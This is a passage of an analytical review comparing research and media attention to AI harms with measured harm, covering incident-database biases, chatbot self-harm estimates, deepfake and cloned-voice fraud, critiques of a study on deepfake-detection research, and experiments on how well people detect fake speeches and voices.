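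The report must also fit the database's definition of an incident, which tends to exclude damage that builds up without any single event.

The biases at each filter multiply together. The table uses invented figures to trace 1,000 forged videos of politicians and 1,000 cloned-voice calls that each cost a family money.

| Filter | Videos that pass | Videos left | Calls that pass | Calls left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
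| Detection | 90% | 900 | 80% | 800 |
| Attribution | 90% | 810 | 50% | 400 |
| Recording | 90% | 729 | 50% | 200 |
| Disclosure | 90% | 656 | 30% | 60 |
| Capture | 50% | 328 | 20% | 12 |

A forged video is at most three times as likely as a call to pass any one filter, yet 27 times as many videos reach the database. Someone counting entries would think forged videos were 27 times as common as calls, although the two are equally common in this example.

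The pass rates can also change. If newspapers began writing about voice cloning and attribution for calls rose from 50% to 75%, the number of entries would grow from 12 to 18 even if the number of calls stayed the same. If the rates hold steady from one year to the next, twice as many calls produce twice as many entries, so the framework team trusts trends more than totals. It also acknowledges that the rates often don't hold steady, since viral stories and new reporting rules change how much gets reported.

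The team expects databases to include harms that are sudden, dramatic, new and obviously due to AI, such as a chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral or a fatal crash involving a self-driving car, especially when the victim is well-off, speaks English and is willing to talk. It gives cases of algorithmic bias that go through the courts a moderate chance of being included. It considers slow, diffuse harms to marginalised people the least likely to be included, such as a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. These are judgements rather than measurements. They closely resemble what the theories of availability and attenuation predict about the news, which is to be expected because the databases are built from news reports.

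### Chatbots and self-harm

Even a complete list of incidents would not measure exposure, the number of opportunities for harm. The framework team therefore estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, and divides harm by exposure to get the risk in each. The team calls the trend "mitigating" if exposure rises while risk falls, and "escalating" if both rise. If the evidence is too weak to support either label, it calls the question "unclassifiable".

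Self-driving car crashes are easy to count because US regulators require companies to report them. Companies reported 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The team estimates that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from more than nine to under six while the number of crashes nearly doubled.

No authority collects reports of self-harm linked to chatbots, and the companies haven't published the usage data the team needed. The team searched the OECD monitor and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After cleaning, these amounted to one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025. Much of the gap between entries and people harmed is probably due to repeated coverage of the same deaths and to articles about the danger in general.

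The team treated the database count as a lower bound and built a second estimate from surveys and other indirect figures.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| People harmed, after cleaning | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmful conversations (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Conversations in which the harm could occur (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
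| Share of those conversations that were harmful | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Conversations became less risky on average, but there were three times as many of them. The harmful share fell from 60% to about a third, while the number of harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. If the share had stayed at 60%, 7.2 million of the 12 million conversations would have been harmful. The team's rules count this change as mitigating, although an earlier version of the analysis labelled the same question escalating.

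The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The surveys measure closely related behaviour, and the team assumes that they also describe people who talk to chatbots about self-harm.
- The surveys and other figures have to mean the same thing in both years, or the change between them could come from a change in definition.
- A harmful conversation has to be a sensible unit. One person can have many, and most presumably don't end in injury. The estimate for 2025 is a million times the number of people in the cleaned list, so the two figures measure very different things.
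- Errors in the four estimates have to be unrelated to one another.

The conclusion that the risk fell is fairly fragile. It would reverse if there had been more than 7.2 million relevant conversations in 2024 instead of the estimated 4 million. If each of the four estimates has a 95% range from half to double its value, the team's formula for combining these uncertainties gives about an 80% chance that the risk per conversation fell. OpenAI could estimate the trend much better from its own records. It said in October 2025 that over a million people a week talked to ChatGPT about suicide, but a single figure doesn't show a trend, and some of those conversations may have helped.

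The database entries reflect news coverage more than harm. Eighty-five entries over two years concerned five people, which fits the prediction that deaths after long chatbot conversations would attract heavy coverage despite being a text harm. The number of entries grew almost tenfold, while the estimated number of harmful conversations less than doubled. Journalists were presumably more alert to such deaths after the first lawsuits, so the assumption that reporting stayed steady is almost certainly wrong here.

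### Deepfake scams and cloned voices

The framework team also asked how many Americans lose money to deepfake investment scams, and reached two different answers. In its first analysis, a language model searched the AI Incident Database and found 13 matching incidents in 2024 and 21 in 2025. The team measured exposure as the number of US adults who could encounter such a scam online, about 249 million in both years. Because incidents rose while exposure stayed flat, the harm appeared to be escalating.

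That denominator barely changes with the number of scam attempts, because an adult who sees one fake advertisement a year counts the same as an adult who sees one a day. In its later analysis, the team defined exposure as the number of scam attempts, which nobody counts. Security companies report steep increases in related measures, such as a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts against call centres from 2024 to 2025. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds grew only about one and a half times. The team concluded that harm and exposure were both probably rising but couldn't establish which was rising faster, so it called the question unclassifiable. Its best guess was that attempts were growing faster, which would mean that a smaller proportion succeed.

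The database matches are of little help. The 21 incidents for 2025 involved between 23 and 970,166 victims, depending on how their vague descriptions are read. For every full match, the search returned about 14 partial ones, most of them deepfakes in romance scams, political impersonation or identity fraud. The question also combines video, images and voice, so even a firm answer would not have distinguished between them.

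The search found 11 incidents of cloned-voice fraud in 2022–2023 and 101 in 2024–2025, apparently a much clearer rise, but the evidence for the team's classification of the trend as escalating is weak. The team again measured exposure by counting people who could be reached, in this case the 257 million US adults with a phone, although it had abandoned that kind of denominator for investment scams. If cloned-voice calls have become ten times as common, the risk from each call may not have changed.

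Harm is also hard to measure. Americans reported losing $2.7 billion to impostor scams in 2023 and $2.95 billion in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission. Losses therefore rose 9%, while database matches rose ninefold. Scammers may have switched from human impostors to cloned voices while total losses stayed fairly stable, or journalists and contributors may have become much more interested in cloned voices. The 101 later incidents also involved at least 20,918 victims, an average of more than 200 each, so some entries must describe waves of fraud rather than single events, and the total is not comparable with a count of 101 forged videos.

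For both kinds of fraud, the language model normally saw only an incident's title, short description and list of parties. Human raters also disagree about some of these matches. When the team tested the method on chatbots and self-driving cars, the model agreed with human raters slightly more (0.81 for chatbots and 0.69 for self-driving cars, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the raters agreed with each other (0.68 and 0.56). Only three or four people rated incidents for each subject, and the team tested one model once.

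### What the databases contain, by medium

Li and colleagues went through the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC by hand and found 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They sorted the incidents by the kind of output the system produced.

| Output | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 219 | 44% |
| Image | 93 | 19% |
| Video | 76 | 15% |
| Audio | 49 | 10% |
| More than one | 62 | 12% |

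Text accounts for by far the most incidents, 219, but these include many things besides deception and fraud. AI-written scams may be a small part of them, so the high count doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that people overlook harms in writing. Li and colleagues found that hallucination was a common failure in systems that produce text, as when lawyers filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Malicious use was the most common failure for every other type of output. The whole collection also includes 86 incidents involving disputed use of training data and 80 in which people used AI without disclosing it or where it wasn't welcome.

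Malicious use was the most common failure overall, with 198 incidents, and deepfakes featured in most of the harm it caused. Most of the people harmed had not used the AI system themselves. Li and colleagues warn that sensational and widely understood harms such as deepfake impersonation may be over-reported, while concealed use at work or in universities may be under-reported. Severity is also somewhat uncertain because they assumed the worst plausible outcome when a report didn't establish what had happened. For example, they assumed that a woman whose chatbot persuaded her to have her dog put down had made the wrong choice.

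Richards and colleagues examined the 9.4% of incidents in the AI Incident Database in which neither the maker nor the user of the AI was known. Four fifths involved deepfakes. The scams among them mostly used famous faces, which supports the prediction about fame. In one, a French interior decorator transferred $850,000 over 18 months to someone she believed was the actor Brad Pitt. That fraud also relied on written messages, but it made the news because of the film star.

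Incidents can also attract attention when nobody famous is involved. Incidents with no known culprit made up 29% of those that editors had tagged as drawing a public response, about three times their share of the database. One of the most prominent concerned faked nudes of girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, in 2023. Parents organised meetings, newspapers in Britain covered the story, and the police opened an investigation, although they never recovered an image. The victims were unknown to the public, but their parents campaigned, so this case fits Slovic's account of dread better than a theory based on fame.

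### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed or could have harmed someone under 18. The incidents involve older systems such as recommendation algorithms as well as generative AI. Sexualisation accounts for 316 incidents and sexual exploitation for another 131, together a third of the total. A typical case is the 2023 scandal in Almendralejo, Spain, where pupils used an app to make nude pictures of their classmates. Another 409 incidents involve psychological harm, including 79 of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm.

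Jiao and colleagues did not record the medium of each incident. The sexual cases are presumably mostly pictures and videos, while the psychological ones mix chatbots with video apps such as TikTok, which has recommended suicide content to teenagers. The 69 self-harm incidents therefore can't be compared with the five people the framework team found.

The team says its ranking reflects what gets reported. They don't claim that sexualised images harm children more than emotional dependence on a chatbot does. Such dependence builds up in private and rarely produces an event that a reporter can write about. The sources are mostly in English, and every account comes from an adult, such as a journalist, lawyer or regulator.

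Two people coded the incidents. On a sample of 150, their agreement was 0.73 about the type of harm and 0.67 about what had gone wrong. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 on this scale before drawing firm conclusions, so the study's broader finding that failures in how people deploy and govern AI outnumber failures of the models themselves is provisional.

The OECD monitor supplied 1,143 of the 1,331 incidents, or 86%. Jiao and colleagues removed duplicates, but they acknowledge that one product can generate many incidents and that databases may record related events separately. Cleaning reduced 85 chatbot entries to five people, which suggests how large this problem can be. It would be worst for stories that reporters cover repeatedly.

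## Studies that compare attention with harm directly

Incident databases take their entries from the news, so they can't show what the news misses. Research papers are a more independent measure of attention. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza, a machine-learning researcher at the Vector Institute, counted papers on deepfake detection and compared them with the harm deepfakes have done. She concluded that the field had spent almost a decade preparing for fake videos of public figures while the harm came from faked nudes and cloned voices. Her study comes closer than any other to directly testing whether attention follows harm, but some parts are much stronger than others.

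### How Raza counted the research

Raza ran 40 keyword searches in OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly papers, and got 13,159 records. She removed papers with no deepfake term in the title or abstract, papers in predatory journals, editorials, duplicate preprints, and papers with too few citations for their age (a 2019 paper needed ten, a 2024 paper one). She also set aside everything dated 2026, which left 3,124 papers. She then kept only those from a list of conferences and journals, plus preprints with at least five citations, which left 438.

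A simple program sorted the 438. Each kind of threat had a list of phrases worth one to four points each, and a paper went to whichever category scored highest on its title and abstract. Forty-nine papers, including surveys and work on watermarks, named no particular threat. The other 389 came out like this:

| Threat | Papers | Share of 389 |
|---|---|---|
| Face-swap and talking-head video of public figures | 276 | 71.0% |
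| Cloned or synthetic voices | 111 | 28.5% |
| Intimate imagery of private people, including AI-made child abuse images | 1 | 0.3% |
| Fakes that spread through messaging apps | 1 | 0.3% |
| Live calls and streams | 0 | 0% |

Although 111 papers cover voice, Raza argues that most of them address the wrong problem. They follow ASVspoof, a series of challenges about protecting software that identifies people by their voices. Researchers in that tradition test detectors on finished recordings, with no time limit. A grandmother on the phone needs a warning within seconds, based on sound that the line has compressed and partly lost.

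### Weaknesses in the count

Raza's study leaves out text altogether. Papers had to use a term such as "deepfake", "face-swap" or "voice clone" to be collected, so work on detecting machine-written scam emails was very unlikely to be included. Raza names emotional-manipulation fraud among the dominant harms, but a paper about a chatbot posing as a lover would fit none of her categories. Her figures therefore can't show whether researchers neglect harm done through text.

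The label "public figure" is also misleading. Raza put a paper in that category if its main test used one of the standard face benchmarks, which are shared datasets for comparing detectors. She lists ten, and by her descriptions only two feature public figures or celebrities. Three use actors, some of them paid volunteers, and three contain still images rather than video. A detector trained on paid actors has no special connection to politicians, and its developers may have had fraud or pornography in mind, or just wanted to beat the previous score. The 71.0% is therefore better read as the share of papers about forged faces. That is still a heavy concentration, but it doesn't prove that researchers were preparing for a political disaster.

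Nobody read a sample of the papers to check whether the program had sorted them correctly. Raza defends this by pointing out that ties went against her thesis, so a paper that scored equally on faces and abuse imagery counted as abuse imagery. But the program adds up points, and the face category has the most phrases, so a paper about abuse imagery that mentions several face datasets could land in the face category without a tie. Raza also calculated that forged faces would still make up about half of the papers if every doubtful label were wrong in her favour. That calculation only covers errors among the doubtful labels, and the program would assign a label with fairly high confidence to a paper that uses a standard face dataset, whatever the paper was for.

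The choice of venues may matter most for abuse imagery, because it removed 86% of the 3,124 papers. Raza says that conferences on security and human-computer interaction passed her filter but produced few matches. Her printed list of venue names includes some security conferences, but not CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, or FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability in computing. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell presented *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of publicly available tools for making deepfakes of people without their consent, at FAccT. Its title satisfies the keyword rule, but nothing on the printed list matches the conference. Raza reports that the larger set contained too few papers from such venues to change the overall result, but she doesn't give the numbers. Since a program did the sorting, she could have run it on all 3,124 papers with little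 extra work.

### Weaknesses in the harm figures

Raza used five kinds of evidence for harm: FBI complaints, the Internet Watch Foundation's counts, the AI Incident Database, victim surveys and well-known cases. She sensibly gave no total, but the individual kinds of evidence have problems too.

Her "peer-generated" abuse category covers images made by classmates or acquaintances, but her figures for it come mainly from the Internet Watch Foundation, which counts criminal images of children regardless of who made them. Evidence about abuse among peers has to come from elsewhere, mostly the South Korean school cases and surveys of young people.

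Raza also compares growth rates. The number of papers on forged faces grew about 30-fold from 2017–2018 to 2025, while the foundation's count of AI-made abuse videos grew 260-fold in a single year. Much of the increase in videos came from a switch from still images. Growth is also a poor guide to neglect, because a harm that goes from one victim to 200 grows faster than one that goes from a million to two million, but doesn't deserve more research for that reason.

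It isn't clear where Raza got her fraud figures for the years before 2025. She writes that the FBI has flagged complaints involving synthetic media since 2022, that their number has grown more than tenfold, and that losses have reached billions of dollars. The FBI's 2025 report puts AI-linked losses at $893 million. Its table for victims aged 60 and over marks AI complaints as not captured in 2023 and 2024, and its three-year tables for all victims have no AI row. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) also describes the 2025 figures as the first of their kind. Without the earlier numbers, Raza has no basis for stating that voice-clone calls are the fastest-growing deepfake harm by reported loss, because one year of data can't show growth.

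She also judges public-figure video only by its effect on elections, but investment scammers use AI-made videos of celebrities too. Investment scams account for 70.7% of the AI-linked losses the FBI recorded. Celebrity video caused far less than all of those losses, since many of the scams used only chat messages. If it had caused all of them, the shares of research and recorded losses would be almost equal, at 71.0% and 70.7%. Still, fake celebrity video clearly does cost ordinary people money, and a detector that worked on it could be useful.

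### Working out the ratio for voice

Voice is the only one of Raza's underserved harms with both a paper count and official loss figures, so it is the obvious one to try the attention ratio on. Voice accounts for 28.5% of the papers. Its share of the losses depends on which crimes count as voice crimes, and the FBI doesn't define them. It gives one loss figure for distress calls and mentions fake or cloned voices in four broader types of scam.

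| Losses counted as voice fraud | Amount | Share of AI-linked losses | Attention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress calls only | $5 million | 0.56% | 51 |
| All AI-linked business email, romance and employment scams | $61.8 million | 6.9% | 4.1 |
| The same three plus all AI-linked investment scams | $693.9 million | 77.7% | 0.37 |

Voice fraud gets 51 times its fair share of research on the narrowest count and about a third of its fair share on the widest. The answer depends almost entirely on the investment scams. If the other three types count in full, voice fraud is neglected only if cloned voices played a part in more than about 30% of the AI-linked investment losses. Nobody has measured that percentage, so these data can't show whether voice fraud is neglected.

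The papers and losses in the ratio also don't quite cover the same things. The papers are all about deepfakes, which excludes text, while the losses come from every kind of AI-linked fraud, including fraud by chatbot. Some of those losses could be attributed to celebrity video as easily as to voice.

Raza's narrower complaint is that there is no research on detecting fakes during a live call. With zero papers, the ratio of attention to harm is zero whatever the harm share is, so the ratio can't show how large the shortage is. If distress calls make up only 0.56% of the harm, their proportional share of 389 papers is about two, and finding none could easily be due to chance or the choice of keywords. If the widest count is right, the proportional share for voice is about 300 papers, and the shortage is real. The absence of live-call research is a good reason to fund some, but it isn't yet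 evidence of how much is needed.

### The stronger case on abuse imagery

The result for intimate imagery holds up under much rougher tests. One paper out of 389 is 0.26%, about 0.27 times the share of the FBI's AI-linked complaints that concerned the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child (0.96%). People mostly contact that agency about fraud, which probably lowers the share of child abuse complaints. The result reverses only when harm is measured in dollars. One paper would then be more than 200 times the fair share, because the child abuse complaints record almost no financial loss.

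Surveys allow another rough check. In Umbach and colleagues' survey, 2.2% of adults reported a sexual deepfake of themselves, and in McAfee's, 10% reported an AI voice scam. The questions and countries differ, but sexual deepfakes would make up 18% of the two groups combined. Only one of the 112 papers Raza found on the two subjects, or 0.9%, is about sexual deepfakes. If she had found only one in twenty of the existing papers on intimate imagery and all of those on voice, the share would be 15%, which is close to proportional, but those assumptions are heavily unfavorable to her result.

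That comparison covers research on detection, but researchers who study this abuse often work on something else. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) is about the online communities that help people make synthetic intimate images, and its reference list includes work on how teachers see pupils' use of the technology and on how victims seek help. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps the technologies that make the abuse possible. In *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) refer to "extensive prior work" on preventing AI-made child abuse material and the sharing of intimate images. They studied how people create such images of adults because they saw that as a distinct challenge. Nobody has counted this literature as Raza counted detection papers. Her evidence supports the claim that people who build detectors neglect intimate imagery, but not the broader claim that researchers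 do.

### Why detector research stayed with faces

Raza gives three reasons why the imbalance has lasted. The first is that researchers inherit benchmarks. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" released face-swapped videos that put celebrities into pornography. FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset, then set the pattern for research, in which detectors label face videos as real or fake. Around the same time, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described deepfakes as a threat to privacy, democracy and national security, with public figures in their examples. Later detection datasets used newer generators but kept the same task. A graduate student who uses a familiar dataset has existing methods to compare against and a score that reviewers understand, while one who collects recordings of scam calls has to justify every step.

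Raza's claim that benchmarks shape research is plausible, but the evidence for it is partly circular. She classed ten of 13 well-known benchmarks as public-figure faces and three as audio or audio-visual, and she treats the close match with the paper counts as a sign of this influence. Some of the match was bound to appear because she had defined a public-figure paper partly by which benchmark it used. She also left ASVspoof off the list because people in the field call it "anti-spoofing" rather than deepfake detection.

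Better support comes from a neighbouring field. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 papers on AI safety and 4,226 on AI ethics, published from 2020 to 2025, to see how the safety field treats harm to Black communities. Three subjects made up 72% of the safety papers: interpreting what happens inside models, attacking models to find weaknesses, and training them to behave well. Of the safety papers, 93.8% relied on automated scores, compared with 68.5% of the ethics papers. Most of the work documenting harm to Black communities studied people and institutions, which doesn't produce a score. This pattern, which doesn't involve fame or video, suggests that a field tends to study what it can measure easily.

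Raza's next and most convincing explanation is the legal limits on data. Researchers can't collect child abuse images at all, can't share intimate images as they do face videos, and have to ask phone companies or the police for recordings of scam calls. Raza observes that data are scarcer for the harms with more victims. Access to data also explains the 111 papers on voice, which fame doesn't. Cloned voices have never been as famous as deepfakes of presidents, but anybody can record volunteers reading sentences aloud.

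Raza's last explanation is salience. One manipulated video of a head of state brings international coverage, hearings and calls for research proposals, while the public hears about faked nudes and scam calls as annual totals. She says that funding follows the famous cases, but gives no figures on grants. The history of deepfakes also fits this explanation poorly. The videos that made them notorious in 2017 were sexual abuse, so researchers guided by salience alone would have started there. Instead they studied the face-swapping and left out the abuse, which suggests that salience works together with other pressures, such as which data a university will let its staff handle.

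### Can uneven attention be justified?

A lopsided research field isn't necessarily badly organised, and Raza responds to several possible defences of the imbalance. She takes the argument from precaution most seriously. She accepts that a possible election disaster justifies some research on political video, but not devoting most of the field's effort to it.

A rough calculation shows how much harm the precautionary case has to assume. If research should be proportional to harm, and the $893 million in AI-linked losses reported to the FBI stands for all present harm, then forged political video would have to threaten about $2.2 billion of harm a year on average to deserve 71% of the papers. That is a 1% yearly chance of a $220 billion loss, or a 5% chance of a $44 billion one. Someone could reasonably believe that a stolen American election would cost that much. The harm required is actually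 higher, because the calculation leaves out sexual abuse and unreported fraud, and because not all of the 71% is about politics. Still, Raza is too quick to say that precaution can't justify the present ratio on its own, since it could for someone with a pessimistic enough estimate.

Allocating research in proportion to harm is a questionable rule, because a large harm that nobody can reduce deserves less research than a smaller one with an easy fix. Raza says that extra effort on her neglected subjects would prevent more harm than the same effort on public-figure video. She may be right, since researchers often learn more from the first few papers on a subject than from the 277th, but she doesn't estimate how much harm either would prevent.

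Another defence is that detectors prevented the disaster. Raza replies, on the basis of three examples, that people caught the known fakes without detectors. Users and journalists identified an AI video that revived the late Indonesian president Suharto. Fact-checkers flagged the Šimečka recording in Slovakia from its context, and reporters and investigators traced the fake Biden calls. She adds that platforms' transparency reports don't describe detectors running widely enough to protect several national elections, and that nobody has found a fake that would have caused havoc if a detector hadn't stopped it.

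Two of Raza's three examples are audio, so they are weak evidence about whether video detection deterred anyone. Deterrence is also hard to observe, because forgers who give up don't report it. The bigger problem is that Raza's reply weakens her own proposal. If 276 papers on forged faces made no visible difference in the largest election year on record, it isn't obvious that another hundred on voice or intimate imagery would do better. Her partial answer is that detectors should run on phones or within telephone networks, and that researchers should work with hotlines and platforms from the start. But that would take a different kind of research, and moving papers from one category to another wouldn't produce it.

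Concentrating research on the hardest fakes might be reasonable if the resulting detectors also caught the easier ones. Raza searched her 438 papers for any that trained a detector on a standard face benchmark and then tested it on intimate imagery, live phone audio or content from messaging apps, and found none. She also notes that detectors lose a lot of accuracy when they move from one face dataset to another. Only two papers were in those categories, so she was almost certain to find no such test, and she acknowledges that the lack of a test doesn't show that detectors would fail. Whether they would work probably depends on the harm. Some sexual deepfakes are face-swaps, which a face detector might catch, and Ding and Suresh point out that open-source face-swapping models such as DeepFaceLab support many of the nearly 200 "nudifying" programs. A face detector would presumably do worse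 on a picture that keeps the victim's real face and invents the body, and it is no use on a phone call.

Raza disagrees with people who expect detection to fail and would rely instead on provenance, meaning cryptographic records that show where a file came from. In Raza's view, provenance can prove that a news video is authentic but can't show a mother whether the voice on the phone is her daughter's. Makers of faked nudes also have no reason to label them, and messaging apps strip out many of the labels that exist.

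The hardest objection for Raza is that these harms don't need a technical remedy. Scam calls work because people panic, and faked nudes spread because schools and platforms let them, so the useful tools are education, policing and platform rules. Raza replies that AI has multiplied the harm, since schoolchildren couldn't have made such images on that scale before they had the tools. That is true, but it doesn't show that the remedy is technical, because AI can cause a problem that better AI doesn't solve.

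Intimate imagery shows the gap most clearly. Classmates who pass around a faked nude often know that it's fake, and the girl in it is humiliated anyway. Raza largely concedes this, writing that what matters is whether victims have workable recourse, not whether a detector can spot the manipulation. A detector could still help a platform find copies or a victim sort through images. But if detection is only a small part of the remedy, one detection paper in 389 is less troubling than it looks, and it would be more useful to know how much work goes into takedown, policing and support. The objection is weaker for cloned voices, because the fraud depends on the victim believing the voice, and a reliable warning during the call would stop it.

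### Other comparisons

Few other studies compare attention with harm, and none of them breaks down both by medium. The closest is by Rao and colleagues, who compared recorded incidents with the risks that developers and researchers name. The table adds attention ratios calculated from the study's percentages.

| Type of risk | Share of incidents | Share of researchers' risks | Ratio | Share of developers' risks | Ratio |
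|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 22% | 17% | 0.77 | 4% | 0.18 |
| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 0.46 | 10% | 0.77 |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 12% | 1.5 | 3% | 0.38 |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 2% | 7% | 3.5 | 0.6% | 0.3 |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. The developers' low score of 4% on malicious use reflects which warnings people copy more than what developers worry about, because much of what they publish is boilerplate. On Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, 64,116 fact sheets had a section on risk. About 85% of them contained nothing of substance, and 96% of the sections were exact copies of others. Rao and colleagues left the copies in for this comparison, so a warning that one popular model's developers wrote can count thousands of times.

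Researchers' attention to malicious actors would look less proportionate against newer incident data. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses a June 2026 export in which malicious actors were responsible for 567 of 1,498 incidents, or 38%. Dividing the researchers' 17% by that figure gives a ratio of 0.45 instead of 0.77. The researchers' frameworks were the same in both comparisons, but either the incidents had changed or the press had become more interested in them. The two datasets also used different methods to sort incidents into categories.

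Socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18% of the risks researchers identified but only 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues defend this large mismatch as forward-looking, because such harms build up slowly and reporters seldom cover them. Their reasoning resembles the precautionary case for attention to political deepfakes, but slow harms produce few incident reports even when they are already happening, whereas a deepfake that changed an election would probably make the news.

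Companies also look inattentive when researchers compare their policies with incidents. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI companies' policies on which faults outsiders may report, sometimes for a reward. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents linked to these companies, but only 5% of the companies accept reports about them. Academic security papers had a similar slant, with over half covering attacks on the model itself. Dividing one percentage by the other wouldn't measure neglect, because 5% is a share of companies, not of attention. Companies also have a reason for not accepting these reports. OpenAI argued that such problems, unlike a leaky database, aren't separate faults that an engineer can fix directly. Piao and colleagues partly accept this argument. They don't insist that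 companies pay for such reports, but they want companies to track the problems and share the data with outside researchers.

A document can also leave out harms because of its purpose. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the filings record risks to the companies but not harm to the people affected. This is roughly what one would expect, since the filings are written for investors. The researchers don't yet know whether the incidents missing from the filings cost the companies anything.

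*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) is the one broad test of government attention. It compares federal documents on AI with the results of a three-round expert survey, or Delphi study, in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are. Security, robustness and governance came up more often in the documents than most socioeconomic, environmental and emerging risks, and most documents that mentioned a risk gave it no more than a few sentences. Expert ratings partly avoid the circularity of harm data drawn from the news, but for fraud a bigger limitation is that the documents are all specific to AI. Stealing a pension with a cloned voice was already a crime under laws that never mention AI, so a harm can be absent from these documents and still be illegal.

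Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities. They found that company research increasingly concentrates on the period before a model's release, and they list finance, misinformation and persuasive features among the areas with too little research. They counted papers but did not measure harm, so their view that these areas get too little research rests on their own judgement of which areas are risky.

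Text is absent from Raza's count of deepfake research but dominates safety testing, so it is wrong to say that researchers neglect text in general. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), a review of tests for social and ethical risks, found that 75% targeted text, only four targeted audio, and none targeted video. The review suggests this is because text generators reached the public first. The review's count is old, but *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the vast majority of more than 200 known evaluations as text-based.

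Most of these tests, however, check only what a model writes in answer to a single request. Jiao and colleagues explain that this misses some harm to children, because every message in a conversation can comply with a company's rules while the conversation as a whole, over several weeks, makes a child emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Romance-baiting scams work in a similar way. A scammer's model may send only harmless messages, such as good-morning greetings, for a month before anyone mentions cryptocurrency.

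## Experiments on how text, voice and video deceive and persuade

The attention that journalists and researchers give to fake video would be easier to defend if watching one did far more damage than receiving one voice-cloned call or scam message. Experiments can test this directly by randomly assigning people to a medium.

A fake can do damage by making people believe that an event happened, changing their opinion on an issue, or getting them to do something, such as send money. A phone scam that clones a grandson's voice works only if his grandmother believes the call and then pays, whatever her opinions. Propaganda is meant to change opinions, and may do so even in readers who know that a machine wrote the argument. Most experiments on deepfakes measure only belief, by mixing real and fake material and counting how often people can tell which is which.

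### Political speeches as text, sound and video

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, ran five experiments with 2,215 people, and by 2024 had added newer fakes. They registered their plans beforehand, so they couldn't choose a flattering analysis afterwards. In the first experiment, 501 people judged 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Half were fakes, in which software matched the president's lips to a voice actor's recording. Each speech appeared at random as a transcript, audio, silent video or some combination. A later experiment with 1,006 people used fakes voiced by text-to-speech software trained on the two presidents.

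| Form of the speech | Correct answers, voice-actor fakes | Correct answers, synthetic-voice fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Sound only | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

People did worst with transcripts because the only clue in a transcript is whether the politician would say such a thing. Groh and colleagues conclude that people rely more on how someone speaks than on what they say. The 41,313 visitors to the project's website who took the first test got only 43% of transcripts right, worse than guessing.

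The transcripts tested whether people could spot an invented quotation, so the results are not evidence that people are bad at recognising AI-written text. Anyone can type an invented quotation without AI, and a newspaper reader would judge it partly by who had published it. In a scam chat, by contrast, the words do come from whoever is typing, and the lie is about who that is.

Part of the fall from 81% to 65% for sound may come from a change in procedure rather than better fakes. In the first experiment the team told people that half the speeches were fake and gave the right answer after each one, but in the later experiment it did neither. A second experiment isolated the effect of the voice better. Its 302 participants caught 83% of the fake videos that used a voice actor but 72% of those with a synthetic voice.

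Genuine footage can also make a fake voice more convincing. In the fourth experiment, 206 people judged whether clips of the presidents used the real voice or an actor's. Some clips were sound only, and others included genuine footage. People were right about 80% of the time either way, but they thought they were hearing an actor in 55% of the sound clips and only 45% of the videos.

The fifth experiment came closest to ordinary life because the team didn't mention fakes. It asked 200 people what came to mind after each speech and counted how often they raised a suspicion. They did so for 32.4% of the fake videos and 6% of the real ones, 13.0% of the fake audio clips and 8.6% of the real ones, and 7.3% of the fake transcripts and 4.8% of the real ones. People who aren't looking for a cloned voice therefore seem to suspect one only slightly more often than they suspect a real voice.

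### Cloned voices

Trump and Biden have very familiar voices, but fraudsters often copy private people. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 ordinary speakers with ElevenLabs, the commercial service used to make the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire.

Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that voice, the typical listener said yes 83% of the time. The typical listener said yes 100% of the time for two real clips of one person, and 11% of the time for two people who sounded alike. Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

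The matching test is more relevant to distress calls, since a grandmother wants to know whether the caller is her grandson and may not consider that the voice could be cloned. The listeners who judged single clips had heard examples of clones beforehand and, unlike victims, sat calmly at a computer. But the clips averaged only about five seconds, and listeners did better with longer ones. The clones date from 2024, so listeners would probably do worse with current ones.

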